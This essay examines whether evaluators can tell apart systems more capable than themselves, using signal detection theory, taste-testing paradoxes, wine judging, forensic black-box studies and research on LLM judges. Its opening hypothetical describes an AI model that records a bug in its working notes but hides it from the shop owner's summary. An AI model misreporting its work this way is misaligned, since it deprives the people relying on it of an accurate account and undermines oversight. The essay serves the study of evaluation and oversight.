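# Can evaluators reliably discriminate between systems more capable than themselves?

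## The question and how the ability to tell things apart is measured

Evaluating an AI system means finding out what it can do and how it tends to behave. For a long time, evaluators were better at the tasks than the systems they tested. A researcher testing a translation program, for example, could usually read both languages. Current systems outperform most of their evaluators in a growing number of fields. It is an open question whether an evaluator can still tell a better system from a worse one, or a safe one from an unsafe one, when both are more capable than the evaluator.

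Someone who cannot play the violin can immediately hear that a beginner plays worse than a professional, but may hear no difference in quality between two finalists in an international competition. Similarly, suppose a shop owner asks two AI models to write a stock-keeping program that she could not write herself. Both programs run, but one loses orders when two customers pay in the same second. The model that wrote it mentions the flaw in its working notes but leaves it out of its summary for the owner. She needs to find out both that one program is worse and that one model hides its mistakes, but she cannot write a test for the program.

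The judge, or evaluator, decides about a system and can be a person, a panel or a language model (a program that has learned from a large body of text to produce more of it). The judged system is the person, product or model being judged. The capability gap is how far the judged system exceeds the judge on the task. Discrimination means responding differently to things that differ, more often than chance would produce. A judge can do this without being able to do the task, so a capability gap alone does not settle whether the judge can discriminate.

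### Four tasks for a judge

*Grouping in object recognition*, a study of how people read letters, explains that researchers who study the senses treat detecting, discriminating and identifying as separate tasks. Evaluators of more capable systems can usefully separate four tasks: noticing that two systems differ, saying which is better, naming the difference, and saying how large it is.

An evaluator can detect that two systems differ without judging which is better. Companies that sell access to language models return only text, so a seller can advertise one model and answer some requests with a cheaper one. In *API-TAIL* (2026), the company TokenRhythm Technologies describes a statistical test for such swaps. An auditor who has a copy of the advertised model computes how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it, adjusts for harmless differences in settings, and counts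 the answers that remain very surprising. With 200 requests per audit, the test falsely accused each of 26 honest services in at most 6.9% of audits. When a tenth of the answers came from a substitute, it caught the swap in at least 69% of audits for 13 of the 16 combinations of substitute and setting tested. For one combination, it caught essentially none. A positive result doesn't show which model is better. The auditor is also hardly weaker than the system being tested, since the method requires a copy of the advertised model.

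A judge who can tell two systems apart may still not know which is better. The shop owner, for example, may see that her two programs store orders in different ways but have no idea which way is sounder.

Naming things is a separate skill from telling them apart, and it can lag far behind, as the sense of smell shows. The review *The impact of expertise in olfaction* reports that people are excellent at detecting odours and telling them apart, but can identify only about 6 to 22 of them on a first test. In *Is That “Mr.” or “Ms.” Lemon?*, a study of household smells, people are said to usually name about half of a given set without help, and to do much better when they can choose from a list of names.

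Lists help evaluators of AI too, but they include only the differences that somebody thought of beforehand. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* that standard evaluations can therefore miss an unexpected change between two versions of a model. They study model diffing, which searches two models for systematic differences of any kind. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026), a language model reads about twenty pairs of answers and writes a sentence describing how the two sets differ. A statistical test then checks the sentence, because it is easy to write a fluent description of a difference that does not exist.

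A buyer or regulator often most needs to know the size of a difference, which is easy to confuse with the strength of the evidence that a difference exists. Wichchukit and O'Mahony (2010), in *A Transfer of Technology from Engineering*, remind food scientists that statistical significance depends on the number of tests as well as the size of the effect. A judge who picks the better answer in 5,200 of 10,000 pairs has almost certainly detected something, because guessing would score that high less than once in 10,000 attempts, but the effect is tiny. Another judge who is right in six of eight pairs may be good at telling the answers apart, but guessing produces a score at least that high about one time in seven.

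### Quality and disposition

In any of these tasks, judges can be asked to assess either quality or a disposition. Quality is how good a piece of work is, or how able the system that made it is. A disposition is what a system tends to do across situations. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes what a system can do from what it tends to do. Its tests cover 28 tendencies, including risk aversion, need for power, agreeableness and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on subjects one knows nothing about.

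The two properties behave differently when one tries to measure them. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, start from a standard model of test scores, in which a system of ability θ solves a task of difficulty b with probability

P = σ(a(θ − b)).

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and a sets how steeply it rises. In this model more ability never hurts. For a disposition they multiply two such curves:

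P = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)).

Now θ is the strength of the tendency, and success is likely only while θ lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. The constant A scales the peak to 1. The paper's example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5. A reckless system takes the $500 gamble and an overcautious one takes the certain $10, so only a system in between chooses well.

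Higher quality is always better, but to judge a disposition such as caution, someone must first decide how much of it is right, and that amount can change from task to task. The judge also has to observe the system in many situations, because one cautious choice doesn't show that the system is generally cautious.

A weak judge may find dispositions easier to assess in one respect. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wrote easy questions so that a wrong choice would reflect a tendency rather than a lack of skill, and a judge can follow an easy question however capable the system is. The tendencies they estimated on one set of questions also predicted behaviour on held-out tasks. But they had induced those tendencies by instructing the models, and one of the four was a preference for red over blue. This approach could miss a tendency that appears only in work too hard for the judge to follow.

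### Three ways to be the weaker party

A judge can have less skill, information or time than the task of judging a system requires. The shop owner who cannot read code lacks skill. An experienced programmer who sees the finished program without the working notes lacks information, and one who has twenty minutes to review forty thousand lines lacks time. These problems have different remedies. Extra hours would be enough for the hurried programmer, but access to the notes does little for someone who cannot read them. Some proposals for overseeing AI mainly address the lack of skill. One is debate, in which a second model contests the first one's answer in front of the judge.

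In *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested the same judges with different amounts of information. Six language models graded plans in which another model had listed, in order, the software tools it would use to carry out a request. Each judge graded the plans once with the correct plan in view and once without it. The researchers then measured how closely each judge's grades matched those a rule-based program gave the same plans. The match worsened as the requests grew vaguer, and it worsened about one and a half times as fast when the judges could not see the correct plan.

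On the vaguest requests, without the correct plan, the six judges came within five percentage points of one another whichever model they were grading. The judges ranged from a fairly small open model to the most capable models of the time, so extra skill made little difference when the plan was missing. Seeing the plan did not help every judge, though. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's model, matched the program less well with it, by 3.9 points, which Verma and colleagues attributed to over-reliance on the plan.

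### Hits, false alarms and d′

The percentage of right answers is a poor measure of how well a judge discriminates, because it also depends on how readily the judge says yes. Radar operators in the Second World War had to decide whether a mark on a screen was an aircraft or random electrical noise. An operator who reported every mark missed no aircraft but raised constant false alarms. One who reported only the brightest marks raised few false alarms but missed aircraft, and the two may have been equally good at telling aircraft from noise. Signal detection theory separates this ability from the readiness to say yes. Wichchukit and O'Mahony trace the theory from engineering through psychology to food testing, and illustrate it with a taster who receives one sample at a time and says whether it is slightly rancid.

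Each tasting leaves an impression of some strength. The strength varies even for the same food, because saliva dilutes the sample and the memory of earlier samples fades. Plotted by strength, the impressions from fresh samples form one bell curve, and those from rancid samples form an overlapping curve centered slightly higher. The taster says "rancid" whenever an impression exceeds a certain level, called the criterion. Saying "rancid" to a rancid sample is a hit, and saying it to a fresh one is a false alarm.

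The measure d′ (pronounced "dee prime") is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in units of their standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. Nobody can observe the curves directly, but the rates of hits and false alarms are enough to recover the distance:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion p into the point on the standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) that has a share p of the area under the curve to its left. Half of the area lies to the left of 0, so z(0.50) = 0. About 84% lies to the left of 1, so z(0.84) is about 1, and by symmetry z(0.16) is about −1.

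To derive the formula from the picture, we can place the centre of the fresh curve at 0, the centre of the rancid curve at d′ and the criterion at k. The false-alarm rate is the share of the fresh curve above k, so z(false-alarm rate) = −k. The hit rate is the share of the rancid curve above k, so z(hit rate) = d′ − k. Subtracting z(false-alarm rate) from z(hit rate) cancels k and leaves d′.

Wichchukit and O'Mahony describe a judge with 68% hits and 30% false alarms. The table sets beside that judge a far more lenient one.

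| Judge | Hits | False alarms | z(hits) | z(false alarms) | d′ | Criterion k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 68% | 30% | 0.47 | −0.52 | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| Lenient | 95% | 74% | 1.64 | 0.64 | 1.00 | −0.64 |

The lenient judge finds nearly every rancid sample and may seem more perceptive than the balanced judge, but also calls about three-quarters of the fresh samples rancid. The two judges have almost the same d′. If half of the samples are rancid, the balanced judge is right 69% of the time and the lenient judge about 60%. If nine in ten are rancid, the figures are 68% and 88%. The ranking reverses even though neither judge has become better or worse at tasting. Similarly, an auditor who calls most AI models deceptive will catch most of the deceptive ones, but the hit rate alone cannot show whether the auditor can tell them from the honest ones.

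The simple formula assumes both bell curves have the same spread. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested how well three language models tell correct factual answers from incorrect ones over 168,000 trials, and found clearly unequal spreads in all three. When the spreads differ, a d′ computed from a single pair of rates depends partly on where the criterion lies. The usual remedy is to have the judge rate its confidence in each verdict. Each confidence level then serves as a separate criterion, and plotting the hit rates against the false-alarm rates traces a curve. The area under that curve measures discrimination without assuming equal spreads, and runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation.

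Another way round the criterion is to present both items together and have the judge pick the rancid one. Under the same assumptions, the proportion of correct choices is

proportion correct = Φ(d′/√2),

where Φ is the reverse of z: it gives the share of the standard bell curve to the left of a point. The √2 comes from having two noisy impressions instead of one. The judge is right when the rancid sample leaves the stronger impression. The difference between the two impressions is d′ on average, and its standard deviation is √2, because independent variances add. A d′ of 1 therefore gives 76% correct, a d′ of 2 gives 92% and a d′ of 3 gives 98%. At zero the judge is guessing and gets 50%. The judge from the earlier example who was right in 52% of 10,000 pairs has a d′ of about 0.07. (Other formats need other formulas, among them the triangle test, in which a taster looks for the odd one out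 of three samples.)

Forced choice works because a general readiness to say "rancid" doesn't help a judge who must pick one item. Christensen (2023), in *Statistical methodology for sensory discrimination tests and its implementation in sensR*, counts such formats as free of response bias for this reason. Language models introduce a different bias, which is to favor an answer because it comes first or second. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, showed pairs of answers in both orders to 21 model judges. An unbiased judge would have picked each position half of the time. The most biased judge, a small model named Qwen 3 8B, picked one position about 69% of the time. Showing every pair in both orders lets experimenters detect this bias and correct for it.

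### Agreement, accuracy and the reference answer

Researchers often report how much judges agree with themselves or with one another, because they can measure agreement without knowing the correct answers. Agreement is a weak substitute for accuracy, since a judge that always picked the answer on the left would be perfectly consistent but useless. Norman and colleagues found two judges, including Qwen 3 8B, that repeated their own verdicts almost perfectly but had a severe position bias.

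Agreement between different judges can be just as empty. Suppose that two judges each call 95% of a set of AI answers "safe", at random. They will agree on 90.5% of the answers (0.95² + 0.05²). Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

which for this pair is zero. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports real cases of the kind, with high raw agreement and a corrected figure near or even below zero, where the judges gave nearly everything the same label. The correction also matters when one compares a judge with human labels. On a widely used set of conversations, Norman and colleagues calculate, a judge with "85% agreement" has a kappa of about 0.48.

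Kappa corrects for agreement by chance but not for agreement that comes from shared mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) assembled a panel of ten judges from five openly available models, each with two sets of instructions, and had them choose the better of two answers. The average correlation r between two judges' errors was 0.21. A panel of n such judges provides as much statistical information as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges, which is about 3.5 for this panel. This number describes how precisely the votes estimate an error rate, and does not mean that three or four judges could replace the ten. Better judges shared more of their errors. Three frontier models from different companies were each right on 91–93% of the pairs, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

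Judges sometimes agree more when they have less information. In a study by Verma and colleagues, six judges gave identical marks 79.1% of the time when they could see the correct plan and 92.6% of the time when they could not, but on the vaguest requests most of them were less accurate without it. The judges were told to give full marks by default, and they tended to do so when they could not spot an error. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four model judges were all more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians, so polling more of them would not have brought the verdict closer to that clinician's.

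Researchers can detect a position bias, or agreement no better than chance, from the verdicts alone. To measure how often judges are wrong, and how often they make the same mistake, researchers need a reference answer, which is a correct answer known independently of the judge, to score the verdicts against. Calculating d′ also requires one, because researchers must know which samples were rancid. If the judge also supplies the reference answer, the score measures only consistency. Using a second judge of the same kind is little better, because such judges share many mistakes. Verma and colleagues chose a rule-based scorer for this reason, arguing that another language model would bring back the same doubt "one level up". Even a careful reference has errors, however. When they compared the scorer with a human annotator on 120 records, the two matched on 92.7% of the marks overall and on 82.5%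 for one of the four criteria.

References for dispositions are harder to find. For the battery of 28 tendencies, Romero and colleagues had one language model write test questions and give, for each question, the range of the tendency in which a system should answer correctly. A second model estimated the range without seeing the first model's answer. On a seven-step scale, the two ranges were identical for 30.5% of the questions and within one step at both ends for 83.2%. Both percentages measure agreement between the two models, and the true ranges remain unknown.

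An accurate reference is hard to get when the judged system is the most capable one available. For a weaker system, researchers can take the reference from a stronger system or a human expert. For the most capable system, there may be no stronger source, and errors in the reference can reverse the ranking. Suppose that experts supply the reference answers and are right on 95 questions out of 100, while the system is right on all 100. The system scores 95. A rival that gives the same answers as the experts, including their five mistakes, scores 100 and ranks first despite being less accurate.

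Researchers have several ways round this problem, but each works only in some cases. Some answers, such as the factors of a large number, are hard to find but easy to check, though a business strategy or a research plan can't be checked this way. Forecasts can eventually be checked against events, often too late for the decisions that depended on them. Researchers can also put an error into a sound piece of work, or train a tendency into a model, and see whether judges find it. They then know the right answer, but a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arose by itself. Or they can pick questions that experts have already settled and ask a judge who doesn't know the answers to decide. This reproduces a capability gap while still allowing researchers to score the judge. Whether the result carries over to a system that outperforms the experts too depends on whether its mistakes resemble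 the ones the experts knew how to recognise.

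## Food tasters who detect a difference under one question and miss it under another

When a food company changes a recipe, it usually wants to know whether anyone will notice, so it gives a panel of tasters samples of the old and new products and counts how often they can tell them apart. The experimenter knows which sample is which and can ask the same people different questions about the same samples. The results therefore show how much of a judge's failure can come from the question, although these experiments involve no capability gap.

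### The tests

Wichchukit and O'Mahony warn against asking tasters whether two samples taste the same or different if the difference is small. They explain that each taster has a private threshold for how far apart two impressions must be to count as different, and that this threshold varies between people and from one day to the next. Two spoonfuls from the same jar rarely leave exactly the same impression, so a taster with a low threshold will call them different.

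Panels therefore often use tests in which every taster has to pick a sample. In the triangle test, the taster receives three samples, two of them identical, and looks for the odd one out. *A methodological review in sensory analyses of chicken meat* notes that tasters who are unsure must guess rather than answer "no difference". In the duo-trio test, the taster first tries a reference sample and then says which of two others matches it. In three-alternative forced choice, the taster again receives three samples, two of them identical, but the experimenter names the property that differs, for example by asking for the sweetest sample. A taster who guesses will be right a third of the time in the triangle test and in three-alternative forced choice, and half the time in the duo-trio test.

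The triangle and duo-trio tests seem well suited to judges who know little about what they are judging. O'Connor, Guhl and colleagues repeat a textbook example about Burgundy and claret in *Some Memories are Odder than Others*. A novice cannot say what makes a wine taste like Burgundy, but can still try to find the one glass of three that tastes different. An experimenter who doesn't know how two products differ can also use the triangle test, whereas three-alternative forced choice requires knowing which property to ask about.

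### The paradox of the discriminatory nondiscriminators

In 1953 Byer and Abrams published a taste experiment that compared ways of questioning tasters. Some tasters chose the wrong sample when asked for the odd one out, which suggested that they could not taste the difference. Yet the same tasters did better than chance when asked which sample was strongest. The statistician N. T. Gridgeman returned to these puzzling results in 1970. The tasters became known as "discriminatory nondiscriminators".

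The result is a paradox only under a particular theory of tasting, in which a taster either notices the difference and answers correctly or notices nothing and guesses. *Sensory Testing*, a statistician's introduction to the subject, describes an earlier proposal of Gridgeman's along these lines. If a share D of tasters notice the difference and the rest guess, with a probability g of guessing right, then

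proportion correct = g + D(1 − g).

If people either always discriminate or always guess, a taster who fails the triangle test must have noticed nothing, and should then find the strongest sample only a third of the time. Christensen calls that assumption almost always unreasonable.

Jan Frijters, a Dutch psychologist, resolved the paradox in 1979 by replacing this theory with the one behind d′, in which every sample leaves an impression whose strength varies from one tasting to the next. His *Obituary* (2022) in *Chemical Senses* explains that picking the most intense sample is easier than picking the odd one out because the taster already knows in which direction the target differs.

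Suppose two cups of plain lemonade leave impressions of sweetness of 2 and 5, and a sweetened cup leaves an impression of 6. A taster asked to find the sweetest cup correctly picks the 6. A taster asked to find the odd one out judges the 5 and the 6 to be most alike and wrongly picks the 2, even though the impressions are the same in both cases. Hosom (2021) makes the general point in *Worksheets for Sensory Difference Testing* that the sample that really differs is more likely to be an extreme value than to be the one furthest from the other two.

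Frijters's theory also predicts the behavior that puzzled Gridgeman. If a taster tries one strong and two weak samples with a d′ of 1, and answers both questions from the same three impressions, both answers will be right in about 37% of trials. In about 27%, the taster will find the strongest sample but miss the odd one. The taster misses the odd one in 58% of trials overall, so the chance of finding the strongest sample after such a miss is 27/58, or about 46%. The notice-or-guess theory allows only 33%.

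### The two strategies as formulas

Christensen calls the strategies "skimming" and "comparison of distances". A skimmer takes the strongest (or weakest) of the three impressions. Let a weak sample's impression have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the strong sample's have mean d′ and the same spread. If the strong sample leaves an impression z, each weak sample falls below it with probability Φ(z), and both do so with probability Φ(z)². Averaging over all the values that z can take gives the chance of a correct answer:

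P(strongest of three) = ∫ φ(z − d′) Φ(z)² dz,

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and the integral runs from −∞ to ∞.

A taster who compares distances is right only when the two weak samples lie closer to each other than either lies to the strong one. This happens when the strong sample is further from the midpoint of the weak pair than one and a half times the gap between them. Dividing each distance by its standard deviation turns the condition into |v| > √3·|u|. Here u comes from the gap between the weak samples and has mean 0, while v comes from the strong sample's distance from their midpoint and has mean m = d′√(2/3). The chance of a correct answer is therefore

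P(odd one of three) = 2 ∫ [Φ(m − √3·u) + Φ(−m − √3·u)] φ(u) du,

with the integral running from 0 to ∞. The second term inside the square brackets covers trials in which the strong sample happens to leave much the weakest impression. The taster then picks it as the odd one and scores a point for an impression that was badly wrong.

In the duo-trio test, the taster picks whichever sample seems closer to the reference, and the formula is

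P(duo-trio) = Φ(d′/√2)·Φ(d′/√6) + [1 − Φ(d′/√2)]·[1 − Φ(d′/√6)].

The product form shows that a correct answer depends on two comparisons, one between the two test samples and one between their midpoint and the reference. The taster answers correctly if both comparisons are right or both are wrong.

At a d′ of 1, the skimmer is right in 63% of trials and the taster looking for the odd one out is right in 42%. Either would be right in 33% by guessing, so the skimmer is 30 percentage points above chance and the other taster is less than 9 above.

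A gap that small takes many trials to detect. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of announcing a difference that does not exist, and want an 80% chance of finding one that does, which they call 80% power. If p₀ is the proportion correct under guessing and p₁ the proportion at the true d′, the usual approximation for the number of trials is

n = [(1.645·√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842·√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]².

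The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the standard bell curve with 95% and 80% of the area to their left. For picking the strongest of three samples, the calculation is (0.775 + 0.405)/0.300 = 3.93, whose square rounds up to 16. For picking the odd one of three, it is (0.775 + 0.415)/0.0847 = 14.06, whose square rounds up to 198. The table also covers the other tests, including the choice between two samples, and repeats the calculation for a difference half as large.

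| Question | Right by guessing | Right at d′ = 1 | Trials needed at d′ = 1 | Trials needed at d′ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of three is strongest? | 33% | 63% | 16 | 65 |
| Which of two is stronger? | 50% | 76% | 21 | 79 |
| Which of three is the odd one? | 33% | 42% | 198 | about 2,740 |
| Which of two matches the reference? | 50% | 58% | about 225 | about 3,100 |

Halving the difference multiplies the number of trials needed to detect it by about 4 when the taster knows what to look for and by about 14 when the taster does not. The second figure is larger because, as Christensen points out, the slopes of the triangle and duo-trio curves fall to zero as d′ does, so a very small difference hardly raises the score.

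The formula is an approximation, but an exact calculation for the 16 trials gives nearly the same answer. A panel needs at least 9 correct answers out of 16 to rule out guessing at the 5% level. With a d′ of 1, it will get them 80% of the time if it looks for the strongest sample and 18% of the time if it looks for the odd one. For larger panels, the exact power rises and falls as trials are added, because a panel can only give a whole number of correct answers. In Christensen's example, a triangle test at a d′ of 0.9 has 80% power with 297 trials but 77% with 300.

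### The same people under both questions

The calculations assume that changing the question does not change d′. Frijters (1980), in *Three-stimulus procedures in olfactory psychophysics*, tested this with 18 employees of a poultry research institute. They smelled paper strips dipped in linalyl acetate, a scented liquid, at a standard strength and at six others. On separate occasions, they tried to pick the odd strip out of three, the strongest of three, or the weakest of three. Averaged over the six strengths, they found the odd strip 47% of the time and the strongest or weakest 65% of the time.

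Frijters then converted each score into a d′ with the formula for its question and plotted the results against the logarithm of the concentration. The slopes were similar, 3.90 when people were asked for the odd strip and 3.56 when they were asked for the strongest or weakest. He concluded that d′ does not depend on the question. With only 18 people, the data would also fit slopes that differed by up to about one unit, so the experiment does not establish that they are equal. But the slope was, if anything, higher for the odd-strip question, so a sharper sense of smell cannot explain the better scores on the strongest-or-weakest question. Everyone had answered the odd-strip question first, but practice is an unlikely explanation for the same reason.

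Frijters also included sets of three identical strips. When asked which smelled strongest, people chose the first strip 46 times out of 108 and the last only 22 times, because the nose adapts to a smell over successive sniffs. Forced choice removes the yardstick but not the effects of order, so experimenters vary the positions of the samples.

People can also skim without any instruction about what differs. In *Preference can be more powerful than detection of oddity as a test* (1992), people who received two cups of distilled water and one of tap water picked the tap water as their favorite more consistently than they identified it as the odd one. This should not happen under the notice-or-guess theory, because people who notice nothing would choose at random and those who notice the difference could still prefer either kind. Geelhoed, Ennis and MacRae repeated the experiment with additional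 conditions in *Preference gives more consistent judgments than oddity only if the task can be modeled as forced choice*. The advantage disappeared when they gave the preference question the same structure as the search for the odd cup. A model in which everyone had the same d′ and a quarter preferred distilled water fitted all the results very well.

In *The observed variance of dʹ estimates*, Hautus, van Hout and colleagues (2022) had seven judges taste orange-flavored water under three procedures. The average d′ did not differ significantly between procedures. But when the difference was hard to taste, estimates from the triangle test varied more than those from a procedure in which judges compared two samples after tasting a reminder. A single triangle test is therefore unreliable both for detecting a small difference and for estimating its size.

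A judge who knows what to look for can detect a difference that the same judge misses when asked only whether anything differs. A shop owner might be unable to say which of two stock-keeping programs is better, but have much more success if a programmer tells her to compare how many orders each one loses on a busy day. This depends on the programmer knowing that lost orders matter. If the programs differ instead in how safely they store customers' addresses, counting lost orders will leave her guessing, while an open question gives her at least a chance of noticing the difference.

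An open question is also harder to answer when the items can vary in many ways. Three cups of coffee from the same pot still differ a little in temperature, bitterness and smell, and these differences add to the distances a taster must compare to find the odd one. The formulas above leave out this extra variation. ASTM (2020), a standards organisation, restricts its published procedures for estimating d′ to differences along a single dimension with equal spreads.

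### When a panel finds no difference

A panel that fails to find a difference may have tasted identical products or may have been too small. *Membrane Dialysis for Partial Dealcoholization of White Wines* reports triangle tests on wines before and after a process that removes some of their alcohol. For one wine, 14 of 33 judges picked the odd glass out of three, and significance required 17. The paper concludes that the samples did not differ perceptibly. But 14 out of 33 is 42%, the score expected at a d′ of 1, and a triangle test with 33 judges would miss a difference of that size about five times out of six. The paper's confidence interval for the share of people who could tell the wines apart extended up to 34%.

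The tasters in *Divergence in wine characteristics produced by wild and domesticated strains* also scored 42%, on two wines fermented with different yeasts. Sixty-five people took the test six times each, and guessing would very rarely produce that score over 390 trials. As far as anyone can tell, the two panels discriminated equally well, and their reports reached opposite conclusions because this panel completed twelve times as many trials.

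To show that two products are similar, a researcher has to say in advance how large a difference would matter and then collect enough evidence to rule it out. Christensen gives the example of a duo-trio test with 100 trials, meant to show that fewer than a third of people can detect the difference. If exactly a third could, and the rest guessed, 67% of the answers would be correct on average. The chance of 58 or fewer correct answers would then be only about 4%, so a result that low supports the claim of similarity. If the products are truly indistinguishable, the test will support the claim 96% of the time. If a fifth of people can tell them apart, which is still within the margin, it will do so only 38% of the time. A panel that is too small leaves similarity unproven in this kind of test, whereas in an ordinary difference test it makes the products look alike.

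The margin can mislead, because the size of the difference it allows depends on the test. *Unveiling the Aromas and Sensory Evaluation of Hakko Sobacha*, a study of a fermented buckwheat drink, used a triangle test with a margin of 20% of the population. By Christensen's conversion, a 20% share of detectors in a triangle test corresponds to a d′ of 1.29, a larger difference than the percentage suggests. If the two drinks differed in sweetness by that much, people asked to find the sweetest of three would be right 71% of the time. A margin stated in d′ avoids this problem because it represents the same size of difference whatever the question.

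### Wine judges who met the same wine three times

Experienced, expert tasters do not always judge consistently. Robert Hodgson, a Californian winemaker, tested the judges at a major American wine competition from 2005 to 2008, with 65 to 70 judges each year. They worked in panels of four and scored 30 wines at a time. Three of the 30 glasses were poured from the same bottle, and the judges were not told which. About 10% of the judges gave the three glasses scores within a single medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine a bronze and a gold. In his results, published in 2008, Hodgson calculated that the awards depended solely on the quality of the wine in only about half of the panels.

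Scores for the three glasses measure only a judge's noise, while d′ also depends on how far apart the judge scores different wines. A judge who gave every wine a silver medal would pass Hodgson's test without discriminating between any of them. A noisy judge can still separate wines that are very different, and Hodgson's judges were more consistent about the wines they disliked. But when wines are similar in quality, which is when a judge is most needed, scores that vary between bronze and gold for the same wine leave little room for discrimination.

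The format of the competition probably added to the noise. The judges scored each wine on an absolute scale, so they had to remember the boundary between silver and gold. Wichchukit and O'Mahony describe an experiment in which people who knew margarine well either ranked six margarines or tasted them one at a time and said whether each was a particular margarine. They told the margarines apart better when ranking, probably because ranking doesn't require remembering a boundary.

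People who tasted one sample at a time did better if they had first tried all six margarines with labels on than if they had tried only the target, even though the target-only group could go back to it as often as they liked. Training people with examples of what the target is not can thus improve their judgement.

Such knowledge can even help tasters find the odd one out, using a rule that O'Connor and colleagues describe for judges who have learned where the two kinds of sample usually lie. Suppose a taster knows that plain lemonade usually leaves an impression near 4 and sweetened lemonade one near 7. If three cups leave impressions of 2, 5 and 6, the taster asks which kind the middle cup is. A 5 is closer to plain, so there are probably two plain cups, and the taster picks the sweetest as the odd one, which is right this time. The rule comes from research on the senses and may not carry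 over to other judgements. When O'Connor and colleagues asked people to find the odd item among things they had or had not studied earlier, the pattern of errors was the reverse of what both this rule and the comparison of distances predict.

Panels screen their members because people differ in sensitivity. In Hosom's illustration, a third of the population is very sensitive to bitterness, a third is average and a third hardly notices it, so a mixed panel may score poorly even though some members taste the difference easily. Bradley, in *Some Statistical Methods in Taste & Quality Evaluation*, notes that panels have widely used triangle tests to choose their members, but the test is imprecise for this purpose. In *Application of Sensory Evaluation to Understand Fresh Apple Cultivar Acceptance in Kazakhstan*, 27 of 28 people found the odd sample, and the researchers excluded the one who did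 not. When selection depends on a single answer, someone who cannot taste the difference has a one in three chance of being selected. A longer test keeps out guessers but also rejects good tasters. Only 18% of candidates with a d′ of 1 would get the 9 correct answers out of 16 needed to rule out guessing, whereas 80% of them would pass if they had to find the strongest sample instead.

Practice alone did not change how four judges compared salt water with pure water in an experiment that Wichchukit and O'Mahony review. Each judge made more than 2,000 comparisons, saying whether two samples were the same or different. At the end, all four still relied on their own standard for how large a difference had to be before they called the samples different, and none had switched to deciding separately whether each sample was salty. In another experiment, the researchers made judges classify each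 sample as salt or water before comparing the pair, and two of the four judges switched.

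## Forensic examiners tested on samples of known origin

A firearms examiner who receives a bullet from a crime scene has to decide whether a suspect's gun fired it. The hard steel parts of a gun leave scratches and dents in the softer metal of bullets and cartridge cases. Guns of the same model leave similar marks, so the examiner looks through a microscope for small imperfections peculiar to one gun. The examiner then decides whether the two sets of marks agree well enough, without taking measurements or following a numerical rule. In a criminal case, nobody may ever find out whether that decision was right.

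Researchers get around this problem by making the samples themselves. In a "black-box" study, they fire the guns or collect the fingerprints, then send pairs of samples to working examiners without revealing which pairs match. These studies are called black-box because they look at the examiners' verdicts and not the reasoning behind them. Khan and Carriquiry (2023), in *Hierarchical Bayesian non-response models for error rates in forensic black-box studies*, explain that the studies measure accuracy, and sometimes whether an examiner gives the same answer when shown the same samples again and whether different examiners agree.

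### Bullets

Monson, Smith and Peters (2022), in *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, report 8,640 comparisons by 173 American examiners, half of bullets and half of cartridge cases. In each comparison, the examiner received one questioned item and two items from one known gun. About a third of the sets matched. The researchers deliberately made the task hard by using steel ammunition, which takes marks poorly, and guns with consecutively made parts.

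Many of the questioned items had no match, whereas in some earlier studies every item had one. *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* (Guyll, Madon and colleagues, 2023) points out that when every item has a match, an examiner can succeed by finding the most similar candidate. That strategy would be dangerous in a real case, where the most similar gun in the laboratory may not be the one that fired the bullet.

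Examiners could report an identification (same gun), an elimination (different guns) or an inconclusive result. For bullets, their answers were as follows.

| | Identification | Inconclusive | Elimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,405 matching sets | 1,076 | 288 | 41 |
| 2,842 non-matching sets | 20 | 1,861 | 961 |

A false positive (a false alarm in signal detection theory) occurs when an examiner identifies a non-matching set as a match. The 20 false positives are 0.70% of the non-matching sets. Monson and colleagues estimate 0.66% because their model gives each examiner a different error rate. Their estimate for cartridge cases is 0.93%. A false negative occurs when an examiner eliminates a matching set, and the false-negative rates are 2.87% for bullets and 1.87% for cartridge cases.

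Thirteen examiners made 54 of the study's 112 errors, and about 80% of examiners made no errors with bullets. The errors were less concentrated than these figures make them look. Most examiners judged only 15 or 30 sets of bullets, so about 70% would have made no errors if the 61 bullet errors had been distributed at random. But chance does not easily explain the worst cases, such as the examiner who wrongly declared matches in 4 of 18 non-matching sets. The average error rate is therefore a poor guide to any particular examiner's accuracy, and most examiners made too few comparisons for the study to estimate their individual rates.

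### Fingerprints

An examiner can be accurate on average and still answer the same question differently on another day. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) retested 72 examiners from a large black-box study. The examiners had compared latent prints, the kind a finger leaves by accident, with clearer prints from known people. About seven months later, each examiner received 25 of the same pairs again, unaware that they were repeats. The examiners repeated 89.1% of their identifications and 90.1% of their exclusions (the equivalent of eliminations). When they changed their minds, they mostly switched to "inconclusive" rather than to the opposite conclusion.

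The examiners repeated 30% of their false exclusions but none of their four false identifications. Four cases are too few to show that false identifications are momentary slips that a second look would catch. Even if examiners repeated 30% of their false identifications too, there would still be about a one-in-four chance that they repeated none of the four.

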